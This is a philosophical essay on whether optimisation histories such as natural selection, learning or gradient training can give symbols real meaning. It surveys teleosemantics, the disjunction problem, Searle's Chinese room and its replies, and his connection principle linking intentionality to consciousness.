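# Intentionality and symbol grounding: whether meaning is more than optimisation

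## Intentionality, error and optimisation: the terms of the question

Intentionality is the property of being about something. The belief that spring is coming has it, and so do the name of a city, a photograph of a friend and the needle on a fuel gauge. Most things lack it. People have beliefs about icebergs, for example, but icebergs are not about anything (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987, *Intentionality*). What a state or symbol represents is its content. The content of a belief is true or false, and the content of a picture is accurate or inaccurate.

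Philosophers disagree about where this property comes from. Some hold that natural selection, learning and similar processes can produce it, because these processes shape brains and signals according to how well they do some job. Others hold that such shaping is never enough for aboutness, which also requires consciousness. The dispute covers bees and infants as well as adults, and since about 1980 much of it has been about computers.

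Intentionality is easily confused with intending. Intending to do something is only one intentional state among many; someone who fears a dog or remembers a face is also in an intentional state, without planning anything. Jafarov (2019), in *Intentionality and Perception*, notes that the American philosopher John Searle, a central figure in the debate, capitalised "Intentionality" in his 1983 book so that readers would not confuse the two.

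Intensionality, with an s, is a property of sentences. A position in a sentence is intensional if replacing the expression there with another that refers to the same thing can change whether the sentence is true. "Cicero" and "Tully" name the same man, so if Cicero was an orator, Tully was. But Tom may believe that Cicero denounced Catiline without believing that Tully did, so swapping the names can make a report of Tom's beliefs false. Some philosophers have taken this failure as a test for intentionality. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives counterexamples in both directions. A sentence reporting that a blue line on a map represents the St Joseph River attributes aboutness to the line, yet it stays true if we use another name for the river. And mammals run a greater risk of heart failure than flatworms because they have hearts, not because they have kidneys, even if exactly the same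 creatures have both. Replacing "hearts" with "kidneys" in that explanation makes it false, though the explanation doesn't attribute aboutness to anything.

### What a theory has to explain

The philosopher Franz Brentano brought the idea of intentionality into modern philosophy in 1874, claiming that all mental phenomena have it and nothing else does. In a 1911 appendix, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* entry, he wrote that thinking about something, unlike an ordinary relation, requires only that the thinker exist. Cleopatra cannot kiss Caesar unless Caesar exists, but a reader can love Anna Karenina and a child can wait up for Santa Claus, neither of whom exists.

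Dennett and Haugeland deny that the child's thought is about an idea in the child's own mind, even though that idea does exist. They give the case of someone who wants a two-ton diamond. That person already has the idea of one and still wants the diamond. In ordinary cases too, a person who thinks London is crowded is thinking about the city, not their idea of it.

States with content can also misrepresent, which means representing something as so when it is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* entry describes someone who mistakes a crumpled newspaper blowing down the street for a cat. The person's brain state has the content *cat*, and it misrepresents the newspaper because the newspaper is not a cat. If the content were *cat or crumpled newspaper*, there would be no mistake. A theory of content therefore has to assign contents narrow enough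 to allow for error and explain why those contents are the right ones.

The possibility of error is connected with Brentano's observation that thoughts can be about things that do not exist. Someone who mistakes a newspaper for a cat represents the presence of a cat where there is none, which is a simple case of representing something that does not exist. Thoughts about Santa Claus need further explanation, but a theory that does not allow for error cannot begin to explain them.

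### Why correlation is not representation

An explanation would naturally start with the regularities by which one thing indicates another. Smoke means fire, and the rings in a stump mean the age of the tree. Philosophers call this natural meaning, and it does not depend on minds or conventions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that natural meaning cannot be false. Given the right background conditions, the probability of fire given smoke is 1. Smoke from a theatre's smoke machine does not carry the information that there is a fire, so any error belongs to the person who takes it as a sign of one. Likewise, if Colleen's spots mean measles in this sense, then she has measles, whereas the sentence "Colleen has measles" keeps its meaning even when she does not.

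Any theory that explains content by causes alone faces what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose a brain state has the content *dog* because dogs cause it. A fox in bad light causes it too, so the theory must explain why the state then falsely represents a dog rather than correctly representing a dog-or-fox. One proposed solution counts only the causes that operate under normal conditions, which excludes the fox. But the image of a dog on the retina also causes the state under normal conditions, so the theory must still explain why the state represents the dog and not the image.

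*Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning* (Sober, Shapiro and Roche, 2018) argues against the usual verdict. It considers a weaker requirement, on which a belief has a content when the two are positively correlated. The belief must make the content more probable but need not guarantee it, so error is possible. Suppose an animal meets 30 dogs, 10 foxes and 60 other creatures, and a certain brain state occurs on meeting 27 of the dogs and 3 of the foxes. Given the state, the probability of a dog is 0.9, against a base rate of 0.3. If the state means "dog", its three occurrences with foxes are mistakes. But the probability of a dog or a fox, given the state, is 1, against a base rate of 0.4. That correlation is also positive, and on that reading the animal made no mistakes. To deal with this disjunction problem, Sober, Shapiro and Roche identify circumstances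 in which natural selection would lead organisms to form the belief with the narrower content. This seems right, but it relies on much more than correlation.

Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher of mind, tried to choose between the contents without appealing to history. He proposed that foxes set off the dog-state only because dogs do, whereas dogs would still set it off if foxes did not. The encyclopedia's entry on causal theories reports no agreed solution and a recurring suspicion that the proposals assume the notion of meaning they set out to explain.

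The puzzle has an easy answer in the case of a machine. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) describes the coin tester in an American drinks machine, which accepts 25-cent pieces and occasionally a worthless metal slug. The tester goes into the same physical state for both. It counts as a detector of quarters, rather than of quarters-or-slugs, because the people who design, build, own and use it all intend it to detect quarters. Nobody had such intentions for the brain state that dogs set off. If that state is to have a determinate content, something without a mind must fix that content, as those people's intentions do for the coin tester, and optimisation is the leading candidate.

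### Optimisation and its kinds

Optimisation, in the broad sense that the question requires, is any process that makes or keeps things according to how well they meet some criterion, with or without a mind behind it. Four kinds matter most:

- Natural selection. The eye-blink reflex exists today because ancestors whose eyelids shut in time kept the sand out and left more offspring.
- Learning within a lifetime. A child goes on pestering for sweets because pestering has worked before, though perhaps not often.
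- Gradient training. To train a language model, a program compares the model's prediction of the next word in a text with the actual word, works out how the error would change if each of the model's numerical parameters moved slightly, and moves them all so as to reduce it. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the parameters, L for the error, ∇L for its slope and η for the size of the step.
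- Deliberate design. An engineer tries a coin tester on real coins and on slugs, and alters it until it accepts few of the slugs.

These kinds of optimisation nest inside one another. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski describes a chain in which evolution optimised human beings, a human being optimised the training procedure, and the training procedure optimised the language model. Some philosophers would add other kinds to the list, such as the copying of customs from person to person or the brain's retention of some neural connections over others. According to the encyclopedia's entry on teleological theories, there is no agreement about where the list should end.

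Optimisation provides a standard that a thing can fail to meet. In *Naturalizing Intentionality*, Millikan (2014) identifies a thing's natural purpose with the effects that explain why its ancestors or models were reproduced. Because this purpose depends on the thing's history and not on what it can do now, a blink that comes too late still has its purpose, as does a stomach that cannot digest anything. An unfulfilled purpose concerns a state of affairs that never comes about, so Millikan argues that Brentano's strange relation to the non-existent is not confined to minds.

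A stomach has a purpose and can fail at it, but it is not about food or anything else, so failing at a purpose is not enough for misrepresentation. Millikan rejects the objection that a stomach has a purpose only by analogy with things people design. She argues that anyone who makes it assumes what is in dispute, that real purposes must be mental, and leaves unexplained why the stomach doesn't have aboutness by analogy as well. In her view, a purpose brings aboutness with it only when something represents that purpose. The representation must belong to a set of alternatives that correspond to different possible states of affairs, and it must guide another mechanism that has developed to work with it. A stomach has no such alternatives. A honeybee's dance meets both conditions because different dances correspond to different locations of nectar and the watching bees fly accordingly.

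### Original, intrinsic and derived

Maps, sentences and fuel gauges are about things but are not minds, so they seem to refute Brentano. The usual defence, as Speaks presents it, distinguishes original from derived intentionality. Derived intentionality is real meaning that a thing has only because minds use or design it that way. Original intentionality does not come from the intentionality of anything else, and Brentano's defenders reserve it for minds. In a passage that Murphy (2014) quotes, Searle insists that maps and sentences really do have meaning, and that there is nothing figurative about calling a map of California correct. He uses a separate term, as-if intentionality, for talk that is only figurative, such as saying that water "seeks" the valley.

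The best-known account of how words get their meaning goes back to Paul Grice. A speaker utters a sentence intending the audience to form a certain belief by recognising that intention. What the sentence means in a community then depends on what speakers use it to mean. Speaks reports the objection that people also use words in private thought, and often communicate without such an elaborate intention. Millikan rejects the idea that language gets its meaning from thought. She compares language to the bee's dance, which does not pass a thought from bee to bee. A form of words likewise has its own function, which is whatever effect keeps speakers and hearers reproducing it. Most philosophers still derive the meaning of language from that of thought in one way or another.

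Intrinsic intentionality is intentionality that does not depend on anyone's interpretation. Searle uses the phrase for genuine intentionality, as opposed to derived or as-if intentionality. Many writers treat "original" and "intrinsic" as the same idea. Dennett asks whether they are the same, then mostly uses "original" for both. They differ because "original" concerns where a thing's meaning came from, while "intrinsic" concerns what that meaning depends on now.

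| | Needs no interpreter (intrinsic) | Depends on interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| **No other intentionality produced it (original)** | A person's belief that it is raining, on Searle's view | Disputed: the same belief, if no mind or purpose produced it but its content is only whatever the best interpretation of the person would assign |
| **Another thing's intentionality produced it** | Disputed: the internal map of a robot that engineers built and left to fend for itself | A shopping list on paper |

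The robot's engineers may have chosen its every sensor and goal, in which case its map owes whatever meaning it has to them. If they then died and nobody else could read the map, the robot would still steer by it, and would reach its charging station or drive off a cliff. So a thing's meaning could come from the activity of others without needing an interpreter now. Searle would deny that the map means anything to the robot, but calling its meaning derived, in the sense that it came from others, does not show that he is right.

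An optimisation history also does not make intentionality derived. Demski worries that if purposes come from whatever did the optimising, all intentionality will be derived, and a regress will follow. The regress follows only if every optimiser in the chain has intentionality of its own. Dennett speaks of the intentionality of natural selection and concludes that human intentionality derives from it. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, remarks that the phrase would scandalise most biologists. He adds that human intentionality would not be derived merely because natural selection partly explains it. If selection has no content of its own, the intentionality it produced in the first animals to have any was original.

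### The question and three answers

The question is whether the right kind of optimisation history is sufficient for content, necessary but not sufficient, or irrelevant to it.

- It suffices: Demski, on the historical reading of the formula that a thing means what some process has optimised it to reflect, and more or less Dennett, who adds that selection leaves some meanings indeterminate and that no deeper fact settles them.
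- It is necessary but not sufficient: Millikan, who also requires a system of representations that corresponds to the world and guides a cooperating mechanism.
- It is beside the point: Searle, who holds, as Kriegel formulates the thesis, that every intentional state is at least potentially conscious; the phenomenal intentionality theorists, who find the source of content in what it is like to be in a state; and, for the quite different reason that laws do the work, Fodor.

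Whether Millikan gives the first answer or the second depends on what "of the right kind" includes. If it includes her further requirements, that the history shaped one mechanism to produce signals and another to act on them, then she gives the first. No addition to the history would persuade Searle to give that answer.

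## Searle's argument that running a program is not enough for meaning

Searle's view that an optimisation history is irrelevant combines an account of what intentional states are with a separate claim about what produces them. He gave the account in his 1983 book, and Jafarov sets out its main notions. Every intentional state has a content and a psychological mode. Believing that a laptop is on the table, wanting it to be there, and seeing that it is there have the same content in different modes. Two states can also have the same object and mode but different contents, as when the laptop's owner thinks of it as "my laptop" or as "my lovely gadget".

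The mode determines what Searle calls the direction of fit, an idea he took from a story by the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's list has butter on it and he comes home with margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, and changing the list won't fix it. If the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record. Desires and intentions are like the shopping list, because the world has to change to match them. Beliefs are like the detective's record, because they have to match the world as it is.

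The content of an intentional state determines its conditions of satisfaction, which are what must be the case for a belief to be true, a desire fulfilled or an intention carried out. A belief misrepresents when its conditions are not met. Searle also uses these conditions to address Brentano's puzzle about things that do not exist. He counts only existing things as the objects of intentional states, so the belief that the present King of France is bald has no object. It still has conditions of satisfaction, but nothing in the world meets them.

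Some mental states have neither direction of fit. Being sorry about stepping on someone's foot, for example, is neither true nor fulfilled. Searle suggests that such states contain beliefs and desires that do have a direction of fit. On his account, being sorry that p involves at least believing that p and wanting it not to be so. Jafarov objects that a person can imagine something without any such belief or desire, and imagining is still about something. The scheme seems to work well for beliefs and desires but less well for states less like them.

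Perception also has a causal condition. Suppose a mirror slides in front of someone looking at an object, and reflects a second object exactly like it. The experience stays the same, but the person no longer sees the first object, because that object no longer causes the experience. Searle makes this causal requirement part of the experience's content, whereas a causal theory would use causal links with the world to explain why there is any content at all.

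None of this explains where content comes from. A sentence also has truth conditions, but its speakers supplied them. Searle thinks a belief's conditions of satisfaction are internal to it, so it would not be the same belief without them. To have meaning of their own, a computer's symbols would need conditions of this kind that no programmer or user had supplied.

### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argued that running a program is not enough for meaning. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. The program could correctly answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, even though this isn't stated in the story, because it had a "script", a store of general information about restaurants.

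Searle had no quarrel with people who used such programs as tools for studying the mind, a position he named weak AI. His target was strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands the story, and that the program explains how people understand it. To test this he asked what it would be like if his own mind worked as the theory claimed:

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with a large batch of Chinese writing.
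2. He receives a second batch, together with rules in English for matching it with the first. The rules pick out the characters entirely by their shapes, which is all he means by calling them "formal" symbols.
3. He receives a third batch and more rules, which tell him which characters to hand back.
4. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions. They call the characters he returns answers, and the English rules a program.
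5. In time the rules become so good, and he becomes so quick at following them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from those of a native speaker.

The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. Both sets of answers look equally good to them, but he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. He has everything the program could give a computer, so a computer running the program doesn't understand the stories either.

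Searle was more cautious about the second claim of strong AI. He admitted that he had not ruled out that understanding English is just more symbol manipulation, and argued only that nobody had given a reason to believe it is. He also granted that understanding comes in degrees, since he understood some French and less German. But he said that the computer, like his car, understood nothing.

The argument in its narrow form, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* presents it, has two premises. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that gives an understanding of Chinese to any system that runs it. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. So strong AI is false. He also drew a broader argument from the same case:

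1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic: they consist of rules for manipulating symbols according to shape.
2. Minds have contents. Their states are about things.
3. Syntax by itself is not sufficient for content.
4. So running a program is not by itself sufficient for having a mind.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise, which the room is supposed to support. Searle later called it a simple logical truth. A shape doesn't determine a meaning, since "pain" means one thing in English and bread in French. But it doesn't follow by logic alone that no physical process organised by formal rules could have content. The philosopher Margaret Boden objected that a program is not pure syntax, because running it makes a machine do things. Searle answers that the formal program has no causal power except to produce its own next stage. Any other powers belong to the particular machine, and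 a different machine could run the same program without them.

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland attacked Searle's inference from the Chinese room with a parallel case. Someone waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot be electromagnetic waves. The conclusion is wrong because a hand moves far too slowly to make visible light. The Churchlands argued that a man shuffling papers may likewise be a poor guide to what a system as complex as a brain can do. Searle can reply that waves have physical effects of their own and formal rules do not, but the example still weakens the appeal to what seems obvious about the room.

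### What "causal powers" commits Searle to

The abstract of the 1980 paper puts the whole position in two propositions and three consequences:

1. Certain processes in the brain are sufficient for intentionality. Searle takes this to be an empirical fact.
2. Running a program is never by itself sufficient for intentionality.
3. So the brain does not produce intentionality by running a program.
4. Any mechanism that can produce intentionality must have "causal powers equal to those of the brain".
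5. So nobody could create intentionality artificially just by writing programs. They would have to duplicate the brain's causal powers.

Searle calls the fourth statement a trivial consequence of the first, but on a natural reading it doesn't follow. Even if brains are sufficient for intentionality, something very unlike a brain might be sufficient too. The step is trivial only if "causal powers equal to those of the brain" means the power to produce intentionality, which anything that produces intentionality obviously has. Searle seems to intend this meaning. He allows that Martians might have intentional states although their brains are made of different stuff, and compares this with the question whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll.

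Understood this way, the phrase doesn't commit Searle to the view that intentionality requires neurons. It also doesn't help us decide whether a particular machine has intentionality, because it doesn't identify the powers that matter. A silicon chip might or might not have them. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had shown how to build a computer from toilet paper and small stones, and here Searle does go further, remarking that stones, toilet paper, wind and water pipes are "the wrong kind of stuff" for intentionality. He may be right, but the five statements don't support this extra claim.

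Searle accepts that a machine could think, because brains are machines and they think. If engineers built a nervous system sufficiently like ours, he argues, it would think too, because anyone who duplicates the causes can duplicate the effects. He also accepts that a digital computer can think, if the term covers anything that can be described as running a program, since people can be described that way. In *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, Searle (1990) denies only that running a program is enough by itself to make something think.

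This also explains why Searle gives optimisation no special role. Natural selection may be how animals came to have the right causal powers, but on his account anything with the same powers would have intentional states, whatever its history. The artificial nervous system would therefore not have to repeat the evolution of the natural one.

Searle often compares programs that simulate thought with other simulations. A simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and simulated lactation yields no milk. These examples illustrate his view more than they support it, because some simulations do reproduce what they simulate. A program that imitates a pocket calculator, for example, gives correct sums. Searle replies that a computer may print "4" but doesn't know that "4" means four, and that the sum is a sum only to whoever reads it. He and his opponents disagree about whether understanding is more like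 milk or more like arithmetic.

Searle calls his own account of the mind biological naturalism. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he holds that brain processes cause mental phenomena, and that these phenomena are features of the brain, as much a part of biology as digestion. He rejects both dualism and the materialist hope of reducing consciousness and intentionality to something else. A sleeping person still has beliefs, but in his view they count as mental only because they are in principle accessible to consciousness.

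Jafarov argues that Searle doesn't clearly explain how a belief can be both a biological feature of the brain and something with logical properties, such as conditions of satisfaction. Digestion is also biological, but it is neither true nor false. Biological naturalism may be right to place content in the brain, but it doesn't explain why a given brain state is about dogs alone rather than about dogs or foxes. Theories that appeal to selection at least offer a possible explanation.

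### The systems reply

Searle tried his example on researchers in artificial intelligence before he published it, and the best-known response was the systems reply. Its proponents accept that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but argue that the whole system does. The man is only one part of that system, like the central processor of a computer, and the system also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored characters.

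Searle answers by supposing that the man memorises the rules and the characters, does all the work in his head, and leaves the room. The whole system is now inside him. He still doesn't know that the story is about hamburgers, so Searle concludes that the system doesn't know it either.

This disposes of the idea that understanding resides in a man plus bits of paper, which Searle found hard to take seriously. But his conclusion may not follow, because something that goes on inside a person may have abilities that the person lacks. The philosopher Jack Copeland, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, says that parts of the brain solve tensor equations when a fielder catches a cricket ball, though the fielder may be unable to solve any. The philosophers Ned Block and David Cole say that a man who had memorised the program would resemble a case of multiple personality,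 with two minds in one head.

Cole supports this by imagining the conversation in more detail. Suppose the people outside ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers will not describe Searle. The program might also answer questions in Korean, with a different set of memories, and the Chinese-speaking and Korean-speaking respondents might each deny knowing the other's language. If the program creates any understanding, it seems to belong to one or two further minds that exist because the program is running, rather than to the man or the machine.

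Searle had considered a version of this in 1980. He replied that the two subsystems in the man's head are not remotely alike, because one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the other knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". In his view, the only reason to credit the second with understanding is that its answers are good, and he meant the example to show that good answers are not enough. He is right that his opponents can't simply assume good answers are enough, but he also needs an argument that the Chinese subsystem knows only shapes, since they deny this. The man's ignorance is evidence about the man, and doesn't show that no program could be sufficient for understanding. The systems reply doesn't establish that some program is sufficient, either.

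He also argued that the reply implies that far too many things understand. A stomach takes things in, transforms them and sends them on, and at some level of description it runs a program, so it should understand something too. Defenders of the reply can say that only some programs are sufficient, such as those that can sustain a conversation, and that a stomach can't do this. Searle answers that, from the man's point of view, there is no information in the Chinese characters either, and that anyone who wished could treat digestion as information. Here he again assumes that only the man's point of view counts.

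A chess-playing "paper machine" that the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1948 suggests why the room is so persuasive. In it, a person who need not know chess works out the moves from written instructions. Many people would say that the person and the instructions together play chess. They are less willing to say that the person and the instructions in Searle's room together understand Chinese, probably because understanding a language seems to involve being aware of what the words mean. Searle links understanding closely to consciousness, and in a 2010 restatement he describes his conclusion as being about consciousness or intentionality. According to the encyclopedia, the 1980 argument does not directly support this change, since someone who separates understanding from consciousness could accept that the room is not conscious and still think that it understands.

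### The brain simulator reply

Schank's program worked with scripts and questions, and no one supposes that a brain does exactly that. So another group of critics proposed a program that simulates, neuron by neuron, the brain of a native Chinese speaker understanding a story. They argued that if we deny that a machine running this program understands Chinese, we must also deny that the speaker does.

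Searle first remarks that this is an odd reply from a believer in strong AI, since the theory's appeal was that one could understand the mind without studying the brain. He then changes the example so that the man in the room operates a system of water pipes and valves, with one connection for each synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. The man looks up which valves to open, and after all the right "firings" a Chinese answer comes out. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He concludes that the simulation copies the formal pattern of the firings but leaves out what matters, the brain's power to cause intentional states.

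The water pipes are less convincing than the original room, where Searle knew at first hand that following the rules would not teach him Chinese. With the pipes, he relies on the reader's sense that plumbing doesn't understand anything, but a brain examined at the same scale would seem no more promising. The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes this point against Searle, arguing that the brain works by changing concentrations of neurotransmitters, which are meaningless in themselves. We already know that brains produce understanding, which gives Searle a reason to believe that they have the necessary powers, but no reason to believe that the pipes lack them.

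Gradual replacement raises a harder problem. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing the cells of someone's brain, one by one, with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. He suggested that on Searle's view the person would go on talking as before but would eventually stop meaning anything. It is hard to say when that would happen. Searle need not accept this result, because the chips are physical devices that act on the remaining neurons and so might have the causal powers he requires. He would presumably say that whether they do is an empirical question, but it is hard to see what experiment could answer it if no behaviour could ever show the difference.

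The evolution of brains raises the same difficulty. If a creature that understands behaves identically to one that does not, natural selection cannot favour it for its behaviour. Understanding could still have evolved if it was how the brains available to selection produced the right behaviour. It would then have been useful to our ancestors even though some other mechanism could have done the same job.

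Some critics imagine connecting the computer to the world through cameras and limbs, an idea that Harnad developed into the symbol grounding problem. Searle agrees that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit it with intentionality, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He thinks we would stop doing so once we learned that a formal program accounted for everything it did.

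### The thirsty lawn and the falling stone

People outside the room can read the Chinese answers, and the answers mean something to them. To explain how this is possible when the man and the machine understand nothing, Searle relies on his distinction between intrinsic, as-if and derived intentionality. He illustrates it in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* with three remarks about thirst:

- "I am now thirsty, really thirsty." If this is true, the speaker has a conscious feeling that includes a desire to drink. The intentionality is intrinsic.
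- "My lawn is thirsty, really thirsty." The lawn is short of water, and in that condition the speaker would be thirsty, but the lawn wants nothing. This is as-if intentionality, which Searle insists is not a kind of intentionality at all.
- "In French, 'j'ai grand soif' means 'I am very thirsty.'" The same string of letters might have meant something else, or nothing, if French speakers had used it differently. Its intentionality is derived.

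Searle's examples of intrinsic intentionality include ordinary states such as a strong desire for a cold beer. He illustrates the difference between intrinsic and observer-relative features with an object's mass and its being a bathtub. If everyone died, the object would keep its mass, but there would be nobody for whom it was a bathtub. By 1992 he held that computation is also observer-relative, except where a conscious mind actually carries it out. This went beyond his 1980 Chinese room argument that a computer has syntax without meaning, since he now held that even the syntax depends on an observer.

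Searle thinks people easily mistake figurative descriptions for discoveries. He quotes a pharmacology article that calls the gut "a highly intelligent organ" with a "highly developed decision making ability". Nobody, he says, really believes that this "gut brain" decides things as a brain does. Anyone who denies any difference in principle must accept minds everywhere. Everything obeys the laws of nature, so everything behaves with some regularity, and anything regular behaves as if it were following a rule or pursuing an aim. A dropped stone "wants" to reach the centre of the earth, and follows the rule s = ½gt² to get there. Water "tries" to reach the bottom of the hill, and works out the slope and the size of the rocks on its way. If these descriptions were enough for a mind, stones and water would have minds, which is absurd.

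Both examples are physical processes that one can describe as optimising. Water on a hillside tends to move in the direction of steepest descent, which is −∇h if h is the height of the ground. The step that reduces a language model's error, −η∇L, has the same form. Physicists can calculate the path of the falling stone by finding the one that minimises a quantity called the action. So the fact that a process reduces or minimises something is not evidence that it has aims, let alone that it represents anything. A theory that gave content to everything we can figuratively describe as having aims would also give it to water on a hillside.

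Few theories do this. Jafarov thinks the reductio is unfair to Dennett, who had already discussed the case of a lectern. Dennett sees no reason to credit a lectern with believing it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there, because ordinary physics explains why it doesn't move. He reserves beliefs and desires for things, such as people, animals and some computers, whose behaviour is hard to predict in any other way. Searle would not accept this test, but it does exclude the lectern and the stone.

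Theories that appeal to selection exclude stones for a different reason. Stones don't reproduce, so their falling was not selected for its effects, whereas eyelids blink partly because of what earlier blinks achieved. Searle's examples therefore don't settle whether selected systems differ from stones in a way that matters to meaning.

The thermostat is a closer comparison, since somebody made it to respond to temperature. The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle replied that any theory with this consequence is false, and acknowledged that he was giving no argument. He may well be right about thermostats, but any purpose a thermostat has comes from its makers, and an eyelid had no makers. Searle would still treat talk of an eyelid's purpose like talk of the lawn's thirst, because he holds that Darwinian selection contains no norms,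 but that claim needs a separate argument.

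## Whether intentionality depends on consciousness

Psychologists and linguists regularly describe unconscious brain processes as knowing or representing things. The linguist Noam Chomsky, for instance, says that every speaker knows grammatical principles that no amount of reflection would bring to mind. In his 1990 article *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, Searle argued that such descriptions are mistaken, because an unconscious state can be about something only if it is in principle accessible to consciousness. He calls this the connection principle. If it is true, neither selection nor learning can give content to a state that could never be conscious.

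### The argument for the connection principle

Searle gives the fuller version of the argument in chapter 7 of *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. He starts by comparing his belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, which he seldom thinks about, with the myelination of his axons, the fatty coating on his nerve fibres. Neither is conscious, and he assumes that his mental life depends on both. He asks why the belief is nevertheless a mental state and the coating isn't.

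Searle's answer relies on what he calls aspectual shape, the way an intentional state presents its object. A man can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H₂O, even though water is H₂O. Searle adds that this difference must matter to the man himself, not just to somebody describing him.

The argument has seven steps:

1. Only intrinsic intentionality is genuinely mental. As-if intentionality is not.
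2. Unconscious beliefs and desires have intrinsic intentionality. A man in a dreamless sleep literally believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado.
3. Every state with intrinsic intentionality has an aspectual shape.
4. No facts about behaviour or neurons, described as such, can fully account for aspectual shape.
5. While the man sleeps, there is nothing to his belief except neurons and what they are doing.
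6. So his belief can have an aspectual shape only in the sense that it is a possible conscious thought.
7. An unconscious intentional state is therefore a feature of the brain that is capable of causing conscious thoughts.

Searle compares step 7 with calling a substance bleach or poison, which describes its chemistry by what it can do, even when it isn't doing it. Brain damage or repression may prevent a belief from ever becoming conscious, but he thinks they only block a capacity that is still there. If the brain has no such capacity, he holds, there is no intentional state. Chomsky's grammatical principles would then be non-mental features of the brain, as myelin is.

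The philosopher Ned Block asked why there couldn't be a creature with beliefs and desires but no consciousness, which the argument rules out. Searle answers with an argument from the philosopher W. V. Quine. Everything a speaker does is compatible with a certain word meaning "rabbit", but also with it meaning "stage in the life history of a rabbit". Quine concluded that no fact settles which is right. Searle rejects this conclusion for conscious speakers, who do sometimes mean one thing rather than the other, but accepts it for the unconscious creature. Engineers could program the creature to say that it wants water and not H₂O, but nothing would make its word "water" mean what ours does, so it would have no aspectual shapes and therefore no intentionality.

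### Whether neurons can fix an aspectual shape

Step 4 is the weakest. Searle's claim about simple behaviour is well supported, since whatever seeks water also seeks H₂O. For neurons, he imagines a perfect brain science with an instrument that reveals that someone wants water and not H₂O. He says the scientist would still be inferring the desire from the neurons, using a law that connects the two. That seems right, but the need for an inference doesn't show that the neurons fail to produce the aspectual shape.

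Ludwig (1993), in *A Dilemma for Searle's Argument for the Connection Principle*, put this problem most sharply, although he accepts the principle. Searle may mean only that nobody could deduce an aspectual shape from facts about neurons. Then the sleeping man's neurons may still produce one, and there is no need to bring in consciousness. Or he may mean that neurons don't produce aspectual shape. If no neurons do, conscious thoughts lack it too, which contradicts Searle's view that brain processes cause everything mental. If only the neurons behind unconscious states fail to produce it, he has assumed what he set out to prove. Ludwig thinks a better argument would ask what makes an unconscious state one person's rather than another's.

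*Is Intentionality Dependent upon Consciousness?* (Kriegel 2003) is sympathetic to Searle's conclusion but finds the same step the most open to dispute. Neurons have causal and historical relations to things outside the skull, and the theories Searle opposes try to derive aspectual shape from those relations. Searle can reply that any such relation to rabbits is also a relation to undetached rabbit parts. Kriegel then asks what makes a conscious thought about rabbits a thought about rabbits. If it is a subtle natural relation, an unconscious belief could presumably have it too. If it is nothing natural, Searle has given up naturalism, which most philosophers of mind are unwilling to do.

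This does not quite refute Searle, because he could say that whatever natural property makes a brain process conscious also fixes its aspectual shape, and that unconscious processes lack this property. But that would be a hypothesis about the brain, and he doesn't explain how consciousness would fix aspectual shape.

Kriegel also considers giving up step 2. A fish detects an approaching whale and flees. The information carried by its brain state explains its flight, but there may be no fact about whether that information concerns a whale or undetached whale parts. The fish behaves the same way in either case. Unconscious human beliefs might likewise explain behaviour without having determinate content, and only conscious states would be genuinely intentional. This claim is stronger than Searle's, and it leaves open the same question about what consciousness adds.

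Searle's critics can also reject his notion of aspectual shape. Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, takes it to be what others would call the description under which someone is conscious of a thing, and sees no good reason to rule out unconscious descriptions. Millikan's theory of functions goes further by giving the bee's dance a content without mentioning consciousness. Searle argues by elimination, so he has to rule out this alternative too. But functions may not be precise enough to distinguish representing water from representing H₂O, since any ancestor that benefited from finding one also benefited from finding the other.

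### What "accessible in principle" means

The connection principle is also hard to state. If "accessible" meant only that we can suppose a state is conscious without contradiction, the principle would exclude nothing, since we can suppose even that an amoeba is conscious. Kriegel suggests that a state is accessible if it could be conscious without any change in the laws of psychology.

Fodor and Lepore (1994), in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, argue that no available version of Searle's connection principle is both plausible and in conflict with cognitive science. They imagine a pill that makes all the mental processes involved in using language conscious, so that anyone could find out the rules of English by asking an English speaker. Chomsky's theory doesn't rule out such a pill. Chomsky also doesn't deny that people can have conscious thoughts with the same content as the unconscious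 ones, since linguists have such thoughts in their work. Searle contradicts Chomsky only if he claims that each particular unconscious event could itself have been conscious.

Fodor and Lepore doubt this because becoming conscious can change what a state does. When a word is on the tip of someone's tongue, their guesses tend to have the right first letter and the right number of syllables. One explanation is that the brain's record of the word is active, but not active enough to be conscious. Once it is active enough, it has very different effects, so the conscious remembering may be a new event rather than the old one made conscious. They compare this to a whisper and a shout, which can have the same content even though a particular whisper perhaps couldn't have been a shout. They admit that the objection is technical and may show only that Searle needs a better formulation.

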